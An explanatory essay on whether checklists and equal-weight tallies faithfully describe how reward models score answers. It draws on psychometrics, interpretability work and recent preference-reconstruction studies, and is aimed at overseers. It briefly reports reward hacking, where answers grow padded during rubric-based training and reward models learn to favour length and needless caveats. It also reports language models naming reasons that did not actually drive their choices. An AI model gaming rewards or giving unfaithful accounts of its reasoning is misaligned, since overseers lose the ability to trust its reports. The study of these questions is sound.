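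McClelland's remedy is to rank the items by importance and use the ranks as weights, which makes a checklist hardly any longer. He reports that the Automobile Club of Southern California had weighted 11 attributes of 24 cars. With equal weights, the top car was one that scored 59 on the club's scale, while with rank weights it was the club's own top car, which scored 68. In the hardest row of the table above, changing the summary's weights from 1 and 1 to 1 and 2 raises agreement from 69% to 94%, even though the model's weights are 1 and 3.

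### Do a language model's answers trade off?

Whether this applies to reward models depends on the answers they compare. A weak language model produces some answers that are bad in every way, which makes good qualities correlate. A well-trained model produces fewer such answers, and McClelland's argument suggests that more of the remaining differences between its answers should be trade-offs.

Two datasets of human ratings give some evidence of the first half of that shift. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated about 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Coherence averaged 3.64, up from 3.30 in the earlier dataset, whose answers came from a weaker model. Its correlation with helpfulness fell from .63 to .50, probably because nearly every answer was now coherent. An item that almost all answers satisfy rarely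 distinguishes one from another, so its weight hardly matters.

By contrast, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness rose from .85 to .94. This creates a different problem for equal weights, because correctness alone now accounts for most of the variance in helpfulness. An equal-weight sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity would follow helpfulness less closely than correctness does alone, unless the four attributes were on average negatively correlated. In the earlier dataset, the other attributes already added little to correctness. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that its attributes together account for 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and squaring the correlation for correctness gives 72.7%.

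Published correlations between attributes are mostly positive. In *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026), which covers 11,892 answers from six models, correctness correlated only .10 to .17 with completeness, practicality and safety, but those three correlated .27 to .63 with one another. These correlations imply that an equal-weight sum would agree on about 86% of pairs with a reward model that gave correctness three times the weight of each other attribute, and on about 78% with one that gave it six times the weight.

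Those estimates are probably too generous. The correlations pool answers to 991 questions, and a hard question can lower every rating. A reward model compares answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlations are between differences in ratings within a pair.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) comes closer, because its judge, a language model, compared two answers on each of five criteria. A factor analysis of 12,000 of these judgments implies a correlation of about +.85 between correctness and completeness, and about −.28 between completeness and conciseness. If the true weights were 1 and 3, equal weights would agree with them on about 95% of pairs for correctness and completeness, and 81% for completeness and conciseness. The judge's instructions may have contributed to the negative correlation, since they mention that short answers typically score higher on conciseness.

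The grader may also produce some of the positive correlation. Graders who like an essay overall tend to mark up every part of it, which psychologists call a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in essay scoring as the correlation between trait scores that remained after removing what the essay's general quality explained. The average across twelve language-model judges was .26, ranging from .15 to .49. A common precaution is to ask about one item at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does for its main results. The halo effect makes a tally look safer than it is, because if every verdict partly reflects the grader's general opinion, all weightings will give similar results. Those results will reflect the grader's opinion, which may differ from the reward model's scores.

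Answer length also makes many checklist items correlated. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on training with checklists, answers nearly tripled in length during training, and items that require something to be present became easier to satisfy as answers got longer. Items that require something to be absent showed essentially no relationship with length. A checklist of mostly "mentions this" and "includes that" items will therefore have positively correlated items, and its weights will seem not to matter. These items conflict with qualities that length makes worse, such as brevity and also accuracy, since each extra claim can be wrong.

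The clearest signs of strong trade-offs concern helpfulness and safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the two were negatively correlated across differently trained versions of a model, with an R² of .77, which is a correlation of about −.88 and well within McClelland's range. Training a model for both at once moved it along the same line rather than above it, even though some models that supplied the training data scored highly on both. *RMB* (2024) found a similar pattern among strong reward models, where those better at judging helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness. It attributes this to helpfulness favouring detailed answers while harmlessness favours refusals.

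Both findings compare whole models, so they don't give the correlation between two answers to one prompt. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is not universal. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that reward models trained on harmlessness did better than those trained on helpfulness on adversarial tests of helpfulness, which penalize answers that only look helpful.

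Equal weights are therefore likely to do reasonably well on a broad sample of pairs, where most measured correlations are positive and moderate. They should do worst on the pairs where a reviewer most wants to know the model's priorities, such as a detailed answer and a refusal to the same risky request. High average agreement could hide this, because such pairs may be a small part of the sample.

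### Small samples, priors and noisy verdicts

Equal weights also do well for a reason unrelated to how items correlate. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, pointed out that a regression fits some of the noise in its sample and that a few extreme cases can greatly change its weights. Equal weights avoid both problems because they aren't estimated from the data.

Wainer also tried to show that equal weights lose little even when the true weights are known. In his theorem, k uncorrelated items have true weights spread evenly between .25 and .75, and the summary gives each a weight of .5. He put the expected loss at less than k/96 of the variance. The correct figure is k/48, because the average squared gap between such a weight and .5 is 1/48. For three items, the loss is still modest, at about 6 percentage points.

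But Rozeboom (1979) noted that the theorem's premises can hold for at most three items, so it can't justify equal weights on a ten-item checklist. Uncorrelated items can't jointly explain more than 100% of the variance, and an item with a weight in Wainer's range explains about 27% on average, so a fourth item would take the total to 108%.

The usual rules of thumb make the amount of data that fitted weights need to outperform equal weights seem more settled than it is. Newman (1977), in *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies*, compared methods on simulated data and found that equal weights did better only when the true weights were all positive and fairly similar and the sample was smaller than about 50. He concluded that they are appropriate "only in unusual situations". Ridge regression, which keeps fitted weights from becoming extreme, always did better than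 ordinary regression.

Ridge regression also helps explain what a tally assumes. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), started with a regression in which each item's direction is already known and added a prior (an assumption made before seeing the data) that pulls all the weights towards zero. As the prior gets stronger, the weights shrink and their ratios approach 1. Since only the ratios affect which option wins, an infinitely strong prior turns the regression into a tally, and the data no longer influence the weights.

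Parpart and colleagues tested priors of different strengths on 20 data sets that earlier researchers had used to compare simple rules with regression. A prior of intermediate strength did best on every data set, whatever the sample size. Ordinary regression also beat the tally in these tests, because both methods already had the right sign for each weight. When the methods had to learn the signs from a small sample, simple rules could beat regression. So part of the apparent advantage of equal weights comes from getting the signs right.

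Little of this advantage carries over to a reward model, because a developer can collect as many scores as needed. With that much data, an infinitely strong prior is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy, but a weaker one may still be useful. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pull the fitted weights towards a tally instead of towards zero, so abundant data can override the tally and the result can be read as a set of departures from it. A summary built this way could count every item equally except the two or three that clearly carry more weight in the scores.

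The verdicts on the items remain noisy no matter how many scores the developer collects. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that language-model judges changed their verdicts 13.6% of the time on average when asked again at a setting that adds randomness to their output. Judges are not fully stable even with the randomness turned off. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) turned it off, made surface changes to the text such as adding slang or stray punctuation, and found that one kind of change altered 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT judge's. People also disagree about items. After Wang and colleagues discarded about half of all annotations, agreement between annotators (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was .79 for correctness but only .43 for coherence.

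Averaging repeated verdicts reduces the random part of this noise, but it can't correct a judge that misreads an item the same way every time. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that finding such errors requires verdicts already known to be right, and that testing whether a judge depends on the wording of its instructions requires trying different wordings.

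Noise in the verdicts biases the fitted weights, even with unlimited data. Suppose that half of all answers cite a source and that the judge gets this item wrong 10% of the time in either direction. The fitted weight will then be 20% too small, and correlated items may pick up part of the missing weight. This adjustment is right for reproducing the model's scores, because an unreliable verdict should count for less, but it is misleading as a description of the model. Coherence could get a low weight because annotators can't agree on it, not because it has little effect on the model's scores. A tally avoids this mistake, but it counts the least reliable verdict as much as the most reliable.

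### Many weightings, one fit

Under a flat maximum, many weightings predict a reward model's choices about equally well. The exact weights then matter little for prediction, but a good fit does not show which weighting the model uses or why it makes those choices.

Waller (2008), in *Fungible weights in multiple regression*, showed that with three or more items, any set of weights other than the best-fitting one belongs to an infinite family of sets that all fit equally well. Waller called such weights fungible, meaning interchangeable. UCLA OARC's *How can I generate fungible regression weights* describes how to generate sets of weights that explain just half a percentage point less of the variance than the best set. Waller and Jones (2009), in *Locating the extrema of fungible regression weights*, give a way to find the members of a family that are most and least similar to the best-fitting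 weights, which shows how much the weights can differ without a noticeable change in fit.

The positive correlations between items that keep a tally accurate also make the weights hard to determine. If two uncorrelated items have best-fitting weights of .30 each, changing the weights to .35 and .25 loses half a percentage point of explained variance. If the items correlate .9, weights of .46 and .14 lose the same amount. Weights of .35 and .25 describe a model that values the items similarly, while .46 and .14 describe one that values the first item more than three times as much as the second.

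In a hypothetical case, one reward model rewards only how well an answer explains itself, and another rewards only length. If explanation and length correlate .9 across the answers, the two models pick the same winner on 86% of pairs. A checklist that gives both items equal weight agrees with each model on 93% of pairs. A reviewer who saw only the checklist and its agreement rate could not tell whether the model rewards good explanations or padding.

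Wang and colleagues warn that reward models trained only on which answer won may learn to reward length, since longer answers tend to be more helpful. Their reward model scores verbosity separately so that it can distinguish length from quality. The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was .26 in the earlier dataset and .06 in theirs, so the newer ratings contain more unhelpful long answers and good short ones. The two invented models disagree on pairs like these. On the 14% of pairs where they disagree, the equal-weight summary agrees with each model about half the time.

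## Predicting a judge and describing how it decides

In the invented case of explanation and length, a checklist agreed with a reward model on 93% of pairs but didn't show whether the model rewarded explanation or length. The checklist predicts the model well, but whether it is also a faithful summary depends on what a summary is supposed to match.

### Five things a summary can match

| What matches | How to check it |
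|---|---|
| Choices on ordinary pairs | Count how often the summary and the model pick the same winner |
| Scores | Compare the gaps between answers, not only their order |
| The deciding reason | Compare which item did most for the winner in each pair |
| The response to an edit | Change one feature of an answer and see how far each total moves |
| The composition rule | Change features together, in every combination |

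The list runs from easy to hard, and a summary can match a model at any point on the list and fail at the next. The order isn't strictly logical, though, since a summary could identify the right reasons and still get the scores wrong.

A tally can make the same choices as a reward model without matching its scores. Suppose three answers meet one, two and three items on a checklist, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.1 and 9. The tally and the model rank the answers in the same order, but the tally spaces them equally. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the model's scores give the second answer a 52% chance of beating the first, and the third a more than 99.9% chance of beating the second.

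A summary can also predict every score correctly while misdescribing how the model reaches it. Suppose all the long answers in a sample cite a source and none of the short ones do. A summary that adds 2 points for citing a source will then give the same scores as a model that adds 2 points for length.

Now suppose a model gives 3 points for a correct answer and 2 more for citing a source, but counts the source only if the answer is correct. The summary gives 3 points for correctness and 2 for a source, whether or not the answer is correct. As long as no wrong answer in the sample cites a source, the summary and the model give identical scores. They also prefer one answer over another for the same reason, which is correctness when one answer is wrong and the source when both are right. If someone then adds a source to a wrong answer, the summary's score rises by 2 but the model's doesn't change.

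Testing single edits can also miss interactions between faults. A model might subtract 1 point for rudeness and 1 point for a factual error, but 10 points for an answer with both. If ordinary answers have neither fault, an additive summary will correctly predict the effect of introducing either one alone, but it will predict a loss of 2 points for both together instead of the actual 10.

Even if a rule matched a model's choices on every combination, it would not reveal the steps the model goes through. A weighted sum with doubling weights picks the same winners as a priority rule, although only the sum uses every item. Similarly, multiplying positive quantities always picks the same winner as adding their logarithms.

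### Formulas that simulate a judge

A formula can reproduce a judge's answers without describing how the judge reaches them. Psychologists call such a formula a "paramorphic representation". *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) is the source of the term. In mineralogy, a paramorph is a crystal whose internal structure has changed while its chemical composition and outward shape stayed the same.

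Hoffman, writing about clinicians who turn test scores into diagnoses, used "mental process" to mean the relationship between the information a judge receives and the resulting judgment. This is more modest than the term's other meanings, a private experience, which nobody else can observe, or a physical event in the brain, which the instruments of his day could barely measure. By his definition, a formula describes the process adequately when it "quite effectively predicts judgments for any given set of information". The word "any" makes this a demanding standard. The summary that always gives 2 points for a source would fail it even if no sourced but incorrect answer has turned up yet, because it would score such an answer wrongly.

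Hoffman also showed that the weights in a well-fitting formula can mislead. In his example, a judge's ratings correlate .40 with one item and not at all with a second, and the two items correlate .707 with each other. The best-fitting weights are .80 for the first item and −.566 for the second. The second item would get that weight even if the judge had never seen it.

The weight is negative because the first item mixes something the judge cares about with something irrelevant, the second item measures the irrelevant part, and the formula subtracts it. The same could happen with a reward model whose scores don't depend on length. If the grader's verdicts on "explains the answer well" partly reflect how long the answer is, the fitted formula will give length a large negative weight to correct for this, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model penalizes long answers.

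As a remedy, Hoffman proposed multiplying each weight by the item's own correlation with the judgments and dividing the product by the share of variation that the formula explains. In his example, this gives the first item 100% of the influence and the second none.

### Wrong formulas that fit well

A formula can also fit closely even though its structure is wrong. In a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, which Dawes cited as evidence for equal weights, people judged the value of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness. The experimenters set each ellipse's true value at ij + jk + ik, a sum of products of its values i, j and k on the three dimensions. Yet the plain sum i + j + k correlated .97 with the true value.

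Suppose each dimension runs from 1 to 7 and every combination occurs equally often. An equal-weight sum then fits the true value closely because increasing any dimension always increases that value. The sum explains 94% of the variation, a correlation of .97, but it misses how much each dimension matters in a given case. One more point of size adds 2 to the value of an ellipse with 1s on the other dimensions and 14 to the value of one with 7s, while the best-fitting sum adds 8 every time.

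The sum also ranks some pairs in the wrong order. An ellipse with values of 1, 1 and 7 has a higher sum than one with 2, 3 and 3 (9 against 8) but a lower true value (15 against 21), because the true formula gives higher values to ellipses that are fairly high on every dimension. The close fit depends on the range of values. If the dimensions ran from −3 to 3 under the same formula, the correlation between the sum and the true value would be zero.

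Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, found equally close fits in data from real people. He reanalyzed five experiments in which people made judgments such as the average loudness of several noises or the heaviness of a cylinder. In each experiment, the effect of one feature depended on the level of another, so the data were not additive. The predictions of an additive model still correlated between .964 and .9997 with the data.

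The .964 correlation came from the loudness experiment, where people heard four noises in a row. Changing the third noise from quiet to loud moved their ratings by 1.30 points when the fourth noise was quiet, but by only 0.86 points when it was loud. An additive model can't reproduce this difference, and the correlation barely reflects it. Anderson explains that any plausible model predicts low responses to weak stimuli and high responses to strong ones, which is enough to guarantee a high correlation.

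Anderson recommended varying two features independently and plotting the results, because an additive rule produces parallel lines. It would be easy to test a reward model this way by scoring right and wrong versions of an answer, each with and without a source, and checking whether the source adds the same amount to both. People's ratings are noisy, so Anderson needed statistical tests to show that his lines were not parallel. A reward model's scores don't have this noise, so any difference between the two effects is real, though adding a source also changes other things, such as length.

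Anderson did not judge an additive model by the size of its misfit alone. In the heaviness experiment, one point was out of line, but he kept the model and attributed the misfit to people reaching the end of the rating scale. When people chose a rod halfway in length between two others, he concluded that the model was wrong, even though the misfit was only 0.07% of the systematic variation.

Comparing two formulas to see which fits better is not a safe test either. Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, constructed data without any noise in which the wrong formula wins. In one example, a clinician rates how neurotic patients are from two test scores, and the ratings follow the rule

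rating = 30 + (X₁ − 6) × (4 − X₂)

with X₁ running from 1 to 8 and X₂ from 1 to 3. The rule multiplies, but a weighted sum correlates .930 with the ratings and the standard multiplicative formula only .899. The standard formula multiplies powers of the raw scores, whereas the clinician multiplies their distances from 6 and 4.

The weighted sum also gets direction wrong. It adds 1.5 points for each extra point on the second test, but in the data an extra point raises the rating by as much as 5 when the first score is low and lowers it when the first score is 7 or 8. This is the most serious error a tally can make, because a tally records only each item's direction, and a correlation of .930 does not reveal it.

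In Birnbaum's other example, the ratings are additive, but they rise by one point each time a score doubles. The multiplicative formula correlates more highly with them (.998) than the weighted sum does (.933). Researchers had been comparing these two kinds of formula on real judgments in the same way. Einhorn had found that a multiplicative formula fitted the job rankings of 32 of 37 people better, and Goldberg had found that a weighted sum fitted the judgments of all 29 of his clinicians better. If Birnbaum is right, neither result shows how those people combined the information.

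Noisy verdicts on the items make a wrong additive formula even harder to detect. In *Analysis of Multiplicative Combination Rules*, Busemeyer and Jones examine an item's reliability, the share of its variation that is not measurement error. If two uncorrelated items each have a reliability of .8, their product has a reliability of only .64, and if each has a reliability of .5, the product's is .25. Measurement error therefore weakens an interaction between items more than it weakens their separate effects, and a larger sample does not correct this. If language-model judges make errors on the items, an additive summary could appear to fit a reward model that multiplies them.

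A formula can closely match a model's predictions and still miss what makes the model more accurate than simpler formulas. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a weighted sum to the network's predictions. The sum accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a weighted sum fitted directly to the costs. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over simpler formulas came from the part of its predictions that the weighted sum didn't capture.

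### When prediction is enough

One could reasonably reply that prediction is enough for many purposes. A developer who wants to screen a million answers with little compute can use a checklist that picks the same winners as the reward model and ignore how either works. Goldberg's formulas diagnosed patients better than most of the clinicians they were modeled on, and using them didn't require knowing what the clinicians were thinking. Anderson makes a similar allowance when he compares psychological models to the laws of falling bodies, which leave out friction.

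The reply works if the new cases resemble the ones already tested and the user only needs to know which answer wins. New cases can differ from the tested ones without anyone intending it. In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using the middle 80% of the income range. A weighted sum explained about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions within that range, but only 29% among the lowest-income tenth.

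To judge what a reward model will encourage, an overseer also needs to know how its score would change if answers became longer, more flattering or better sourced. A summary can agree with the model about which answer wins in ordinary pairs without predicting these changes correctly. The overseer does not need to know whether the network literally adds things up or works through a list, provided the summary responds to every relevant edit in the same way as the model.

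### Choices and reasons in language models

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, measured agreement on choices and agreement on reasons separately. They asked language models to choose between two drugs, two policies or two software systems. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. In every pair, each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

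The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each model's choices on 400 problems and tested it on 100 others. They compared it with two rules that need no fitting: a plain tally and an equal-weight sum, which counts a gap between low and high as twice the gap between low and medium.

| Rule | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Fitted weighted sum | 80.4% |
| Equal-weight sum | 69.2% |
| Tally | 63.4% |

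The tally did poorly partly because a tally of four items often ends in a tie. If every combination of ratings were equally likely, about 36% of the pairs would have tied, and the tally would have been right on roughly 71% of the rest. The gap between the fitted and equal-weight sums is consistent with McClelland's argument that weights matter most when every choice is a trade-off.

For each choice, Freedman and Toni also used the weighted sum to infer a deciding attribute, the one that contributed most to the option the sum predicted. The language model named the same attribute 61.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random. When the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases. Many of the mismatches occurred when the top two attributes contributed similar amounts. The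 named and inferred attributes differed 42% of the time in the quarter of cases where those contributions were closest, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

The researchers took 314 cases in which the inferred and named attributes differed and removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions. Removing the inferred attribute changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, while removing the named one changed it in 36.0%. The formula was therefore a better guide to the models' behaviour than their own explanations, although removing the attribute it identified as decisive left the choice unchanged in about four cases out of ten.

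Freedman and Toni also tried two more flexible formulas. All three predicted between 80.4% and 80.6% of the choices, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one over another. Yet the deciding attribute differed between any two formulas in 4 to 7% of cases, which means the inferred reasons depend slightly on the choice of formula.

The 61% figure doesn't measure anything about reward models, which output a score without giving reasons. The attribute it uses as a reference is itself inferred. The task was also simpler than summarizing a reward model, because the attributes came with labels and ratings, whereas in a real answer someone has to find the items and judge whether they apply. The study gives a reason to be careful with any checklist built from a language model's explanations of its own preferences. It also shows that agreement on choices can't be used as a measure of agreement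 on reasons.

### The weighted sum in the last layer

One objection is that a reward model's last layer typically computes the score as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, so a summary of that form would describe how the model computes its score, not just simulate it.

This is true of the last step, but the earlier layers can combine features in any way before the last layer adds the results. One internal number could be high only when an answer is both correct and sourced, so the model in which sources count only for correct answers could have an ordinary last layer. A network that computes Yntema and Torgerson's formula could too. It would need three internal numbers, for ij, jk and ik, and its last layer would give each a weight of 1. Its output would be an equal-weight sum of these products, but not of size, eccentricity and greyness.

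Researchers have tried to make the sum readable with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a combination of many "features", of which only a small fraction are active for any one text. As Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, explain, a linear last layer turns any additive breakdown of the internal numbers into an additive breakdown of the score:

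score ≈ ω₁f₁ + ω₂f₂ + … + constant

Here f is how strongly a feature is active in a particular answer, and ω is a fixed coefficient for that feature. The equation is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't reproduce the internal numbers exactly.

The resulting sum has many terms. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used 16 features for each of the model's internal numbers, and allowed up to 3 features for every 64 internal numbers to be active at once. A model with 4,096 internal numbers would therefore have 65,536 features, with up to 192 active in a single answer.

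Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each feature from texts that activate it, but some of the descriptions fit those texts only loosely. The feature for "ethical considerations", which raises the score, is also active on a stock offer to answer further questions. The feature for derogatory and offensive content, which lowers the score, is active on a mild joke about an American, a Brit and a German in a bar. An overseer who read only the descriptions would misunderstand what the model rewards in those cases.

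Individual features can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature, which raised the scores of good answers to safety prompts and left other scores largely unchanged. Their largest model also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, higher than the conventional models they compared it with. But they designed their reward model around a sparse autoencoder, so its readable sum does not summarize an existing model.

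Beigi and colleagues reconstruct the reward that an existing language model's training seems to have followed. On average, the reconstruction agreed with the original reward model on 85.8% of pairs. They then use the sparse autoencoder to break down the reconstruction, not the original. In a case where training had rewarded length, they found 22 features behind the problem, in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. A checklist would probably cover all of them with a single item, such as "is long". That could be a fair heading, but a reader could not tell from it that the reward for length included a reward for needless caveats.

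Even an exact breakdown of the score can be misleading about what causes it. Each layer of a network adds to the internal numbers, so the score splits exactly into contributions from the network's components. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared the contributions of 64 components in each of two reward models with the effects of an intervention. The intervention replaced a component's activity on the winning answer with its activity on the losing answer and measured how far the score moved. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects. The average correlation between the two rankings was −.256 in one model and −.027 in the other.

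On one pair of answers, a component in the last layer contributed the most to the score, 5.60 points, but swapping it had almost no effect. Swapping a component in the first layer had the largest effect, 30.31 points. Nadaf attributes this to the fact that other parts of the network can compensate for a late component, while all later computation depends on the early ones. The evidence is thin because it rests on only three pairs of answers per model. The components are also parts of the network, not readable features. Nadaf proposes breaking the reward down by feature but has not yet done it.

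### From "predicts well" to "describes faithfully"

An overseer who sees a high agreement rate and concludes that the checklist describes the reward model is relying on a chain of premises:

1. The checklist picks the same winners as the model on the pairs tested. This is a measurement, and for some checklists and some samples it will be true.
2. It will pick the same winners on the pairs that matter. This is a prediction about new cases, and it needs its own test on risky requests, unusual answers and whatever else the original sample lacked.
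3. If it picks the same winners, it does so for the same reasons. This does not follow. Correlated items can stand in for each other, and fungible weights can fit equally well while implying different priorities.
4. If it has the right reasons on those pairs, it will predict what happens when an answer changes. This fails whenever the effect of an item depends on the rest of the answer, as it does for a source that counts only in a correct answer.
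5. If it predicts the effect of each change, it combines the items as the model does. This can fail when two changes happen together, though an overseer can do without it if the summary has also passed tests on the combinations that matter.

A higher agreement rate strengthens the first premise but gives little support to the third and fourth. Testing those requires editing answers and looking at pairs where two equally accurate checklists predict different winners.

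## How closely short lists reproduce preference labels and reward scores

Several recent studies measure how often a short list of criteria picks the same winners as a judge. Most of them compare the list with human preference labels. Only a few compare it with a trained reward model's scores, which tests whether the list faithfully summarizes the model.

Accuracy on preference labels only loosely limits fidelity, or how often a checklist agrees with a reward model. If the checklist predicts 65% of the labels correctly and the reward model predicts 70%, they could agree on anywhere from 35% to 95% of pairs, because they pick the same winner when both are right and when both are wrong. For accuracies a and b, agreement lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|.

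A checklist can match human preference labels much better than a reward model does, and therefore summarize that model poorly. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose criteria that separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and stored them in a bank. For each new prompt, a small network selects six criteria, and a weighted sum of the verdicts on them decides the winner. On RubricBench, a set of pairs in which surface features often mislead judges, the method matched 82.8% of the human labels, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading conventional reward model, matched 61.0%. The checklist would therefore mispredict Skywork's choice on at least 21.8% of those pairs. Sun and colleagues wanted a better judge and did not offer the list as a summary of Skywork.

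### What 32 features recover from human labels

Earlier work, such as a 2023 study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues, analyzed preference data for particular attributes that the researchers had in mind. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, let the data supply the attributes. They applied the same procedure to seven datasets:

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers subtract one answer's list from the other's.
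2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.
3. A language model reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes what distinguishes the answers, such as "uses emojis".
4. Another language model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these verdicts correlate significantly with the feature's values.
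5. A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues used the features to predict the labels and compared the results with those of a reward model they trained on labels from the same datasets. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a pair in which the first answer won gets a higher prediction than a pair in which it lost. Guessing gives .5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The features averaged .672 and the reward model .766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain over guessing (calculating this from the two average AUCs gives 65%).

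The 32 features kept 84% of the gain available from the full embeddings, which implies an AUC of about .705 for the embeddings. Roughly two-thirds of the gap to the reward model therefore existed before the autoencoder reduced the embeddings to 32 features, so the short list is not the main reason for the gap.

This is encouraging for short lists in general, but the predictor used fitted weights and the size of each feature's value, so it was not a tally. It also took those values directly from the autoencoder, so a person with only the written descriptions would probably predict the labels less well. Both AUC figures measure success on human labels, so they do not show how often the 32 features and the reward model agreed.

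Even whether an item on such a list counts for or against an answer depends on the dataset. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, but lowered it in HH-RLHF, an older dataset of paid annotators' choices. Developers often mix such datasets when they train a model, but a tally can count each item in only one direction.

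Movva and colleagues also ran one experiment that connects a list made from labels to a reward model's behaviour. The strongest feature on Chatbot Arena was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. Many of the refused requests were toxic, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. A reward model trained on these votes got 8.9% of the safety questions right on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25%. The researchers then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained again. Accuracy on the safety questions rose to 46.2%, while performance on the rest of the test stayed about the same. The reward model had learned the dislike of refusals from the labels, as a reader of the list would have predicted. This is good evidence about one item with an unusually large effect, but weaker evidence about items with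 smaller effects.

### Lists that a language model writes and applies

Another way to explain labels is to ask a language model for the reasons. In Constitutional AI, a developer writes principles and a model judges answers by them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works from labels back to principles. A language model sees a labelled pair and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and has the model use each one separately to pick winners in the training pairs. It keeps a principle if it applies often enough and its picks match the labels more often than not. To test the final list, a language model reads all of it and picks winners in new pairs.

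Findeis and colleagues found that high agreement in this test can be misleading, because a model may reach it without the principles. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences between answers to instructions, GPT-4o's choices matched most of those preferences without any list, and adding one made little difference.

They therefore reversed every label and generated new principles from the reversed data. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a list and 66% with one. In a larger repeat, the figures were 34% and 61%. The list clearly added information that the model would not have supplied itself. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance with the same lists, so a list's accuracy also depends on the model that applies it.

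### Counting votes or asking a judge

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) separated the list from the rule for combining its items. Of the studies here, it comes closest to testing a tallying rule on language-model answers. The target was again human labels, from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM.

The method first generates principles, then applies each one to every pair and records a vote for A, for B or "not applicable". A composition rule turns the votes into a choice. The researchers ran the process with six language models on each of the three datasets, for 18 combinations. For each combination, they built a list of 30 principles by repeatedly adding the one that most improved the accuracy of a simple vote count on the training pairs.

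They then compared five composition rules:

- Majority vote counts the votes for A and for B, which makes it a tallying rule. Ties go to A.
- Priority vote uses the applicable principle with the highest accuracy on the training pairs and ignores the rest, much like take-the-best.
- A decision tree asks about one principle after another and branches on the answers.
- Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small trees.
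- A language-model judge reads the prompt, both answers and the list, and names a winner.

Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles by discarding those that rarely apply or are often wrong, and by showing a language model where mediocre ones succeed and fail and having it rewrite them. An original principle might be to select the response that "uses bullet points for clarity". A refined one is to favor concrete details unless the prompt asks for brevity.

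These are the averages on new pairs, in per cent:

| Rule | Labels predicted, original principles | Labels predicted, refined principles | Agreement with the judge, original | Agreement with the judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5 | 65.5 | | |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 | 73.4 | 78.4 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 | 71.0 | 75.2 |
| Boosted trees | 61.3 | 64.6 | 72.8 | 76.5 |
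| Decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 74.8 |

The 95% margins are about 2 to 3 points for the labels and 4 to 6 points for the agreement figures. A tally of refined principles therefore predicts labels about as well as the judge does.

Refinement probably helped the count partly because refined principles applied to more pairs. In the training data, an original principle applied to about 14% of pairs on average, and a refined one to about 51%. With 30 principles, that raises the average number of votes per pair from about 4 to about 15.

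With refined principles, the count and the judge were almost equally accurate but picked different winners on 21.6% of pairs. Because one of them must be right whenever they differ, the accuracy figures imply that the judge was right on about 52% of these pairs and the count on 48%. With the original principles, they differed on 26.6% of pairs, and the judge was right on about 57% of them.

If we treat the judge as the model to be summarized, the tally's fidelity is 78.4%. This comparison favors the tally in one way, because the judge was instructed to follow the same 30 principles. A reward model has no such instructions, and nobody knows in advance which principles describe it.

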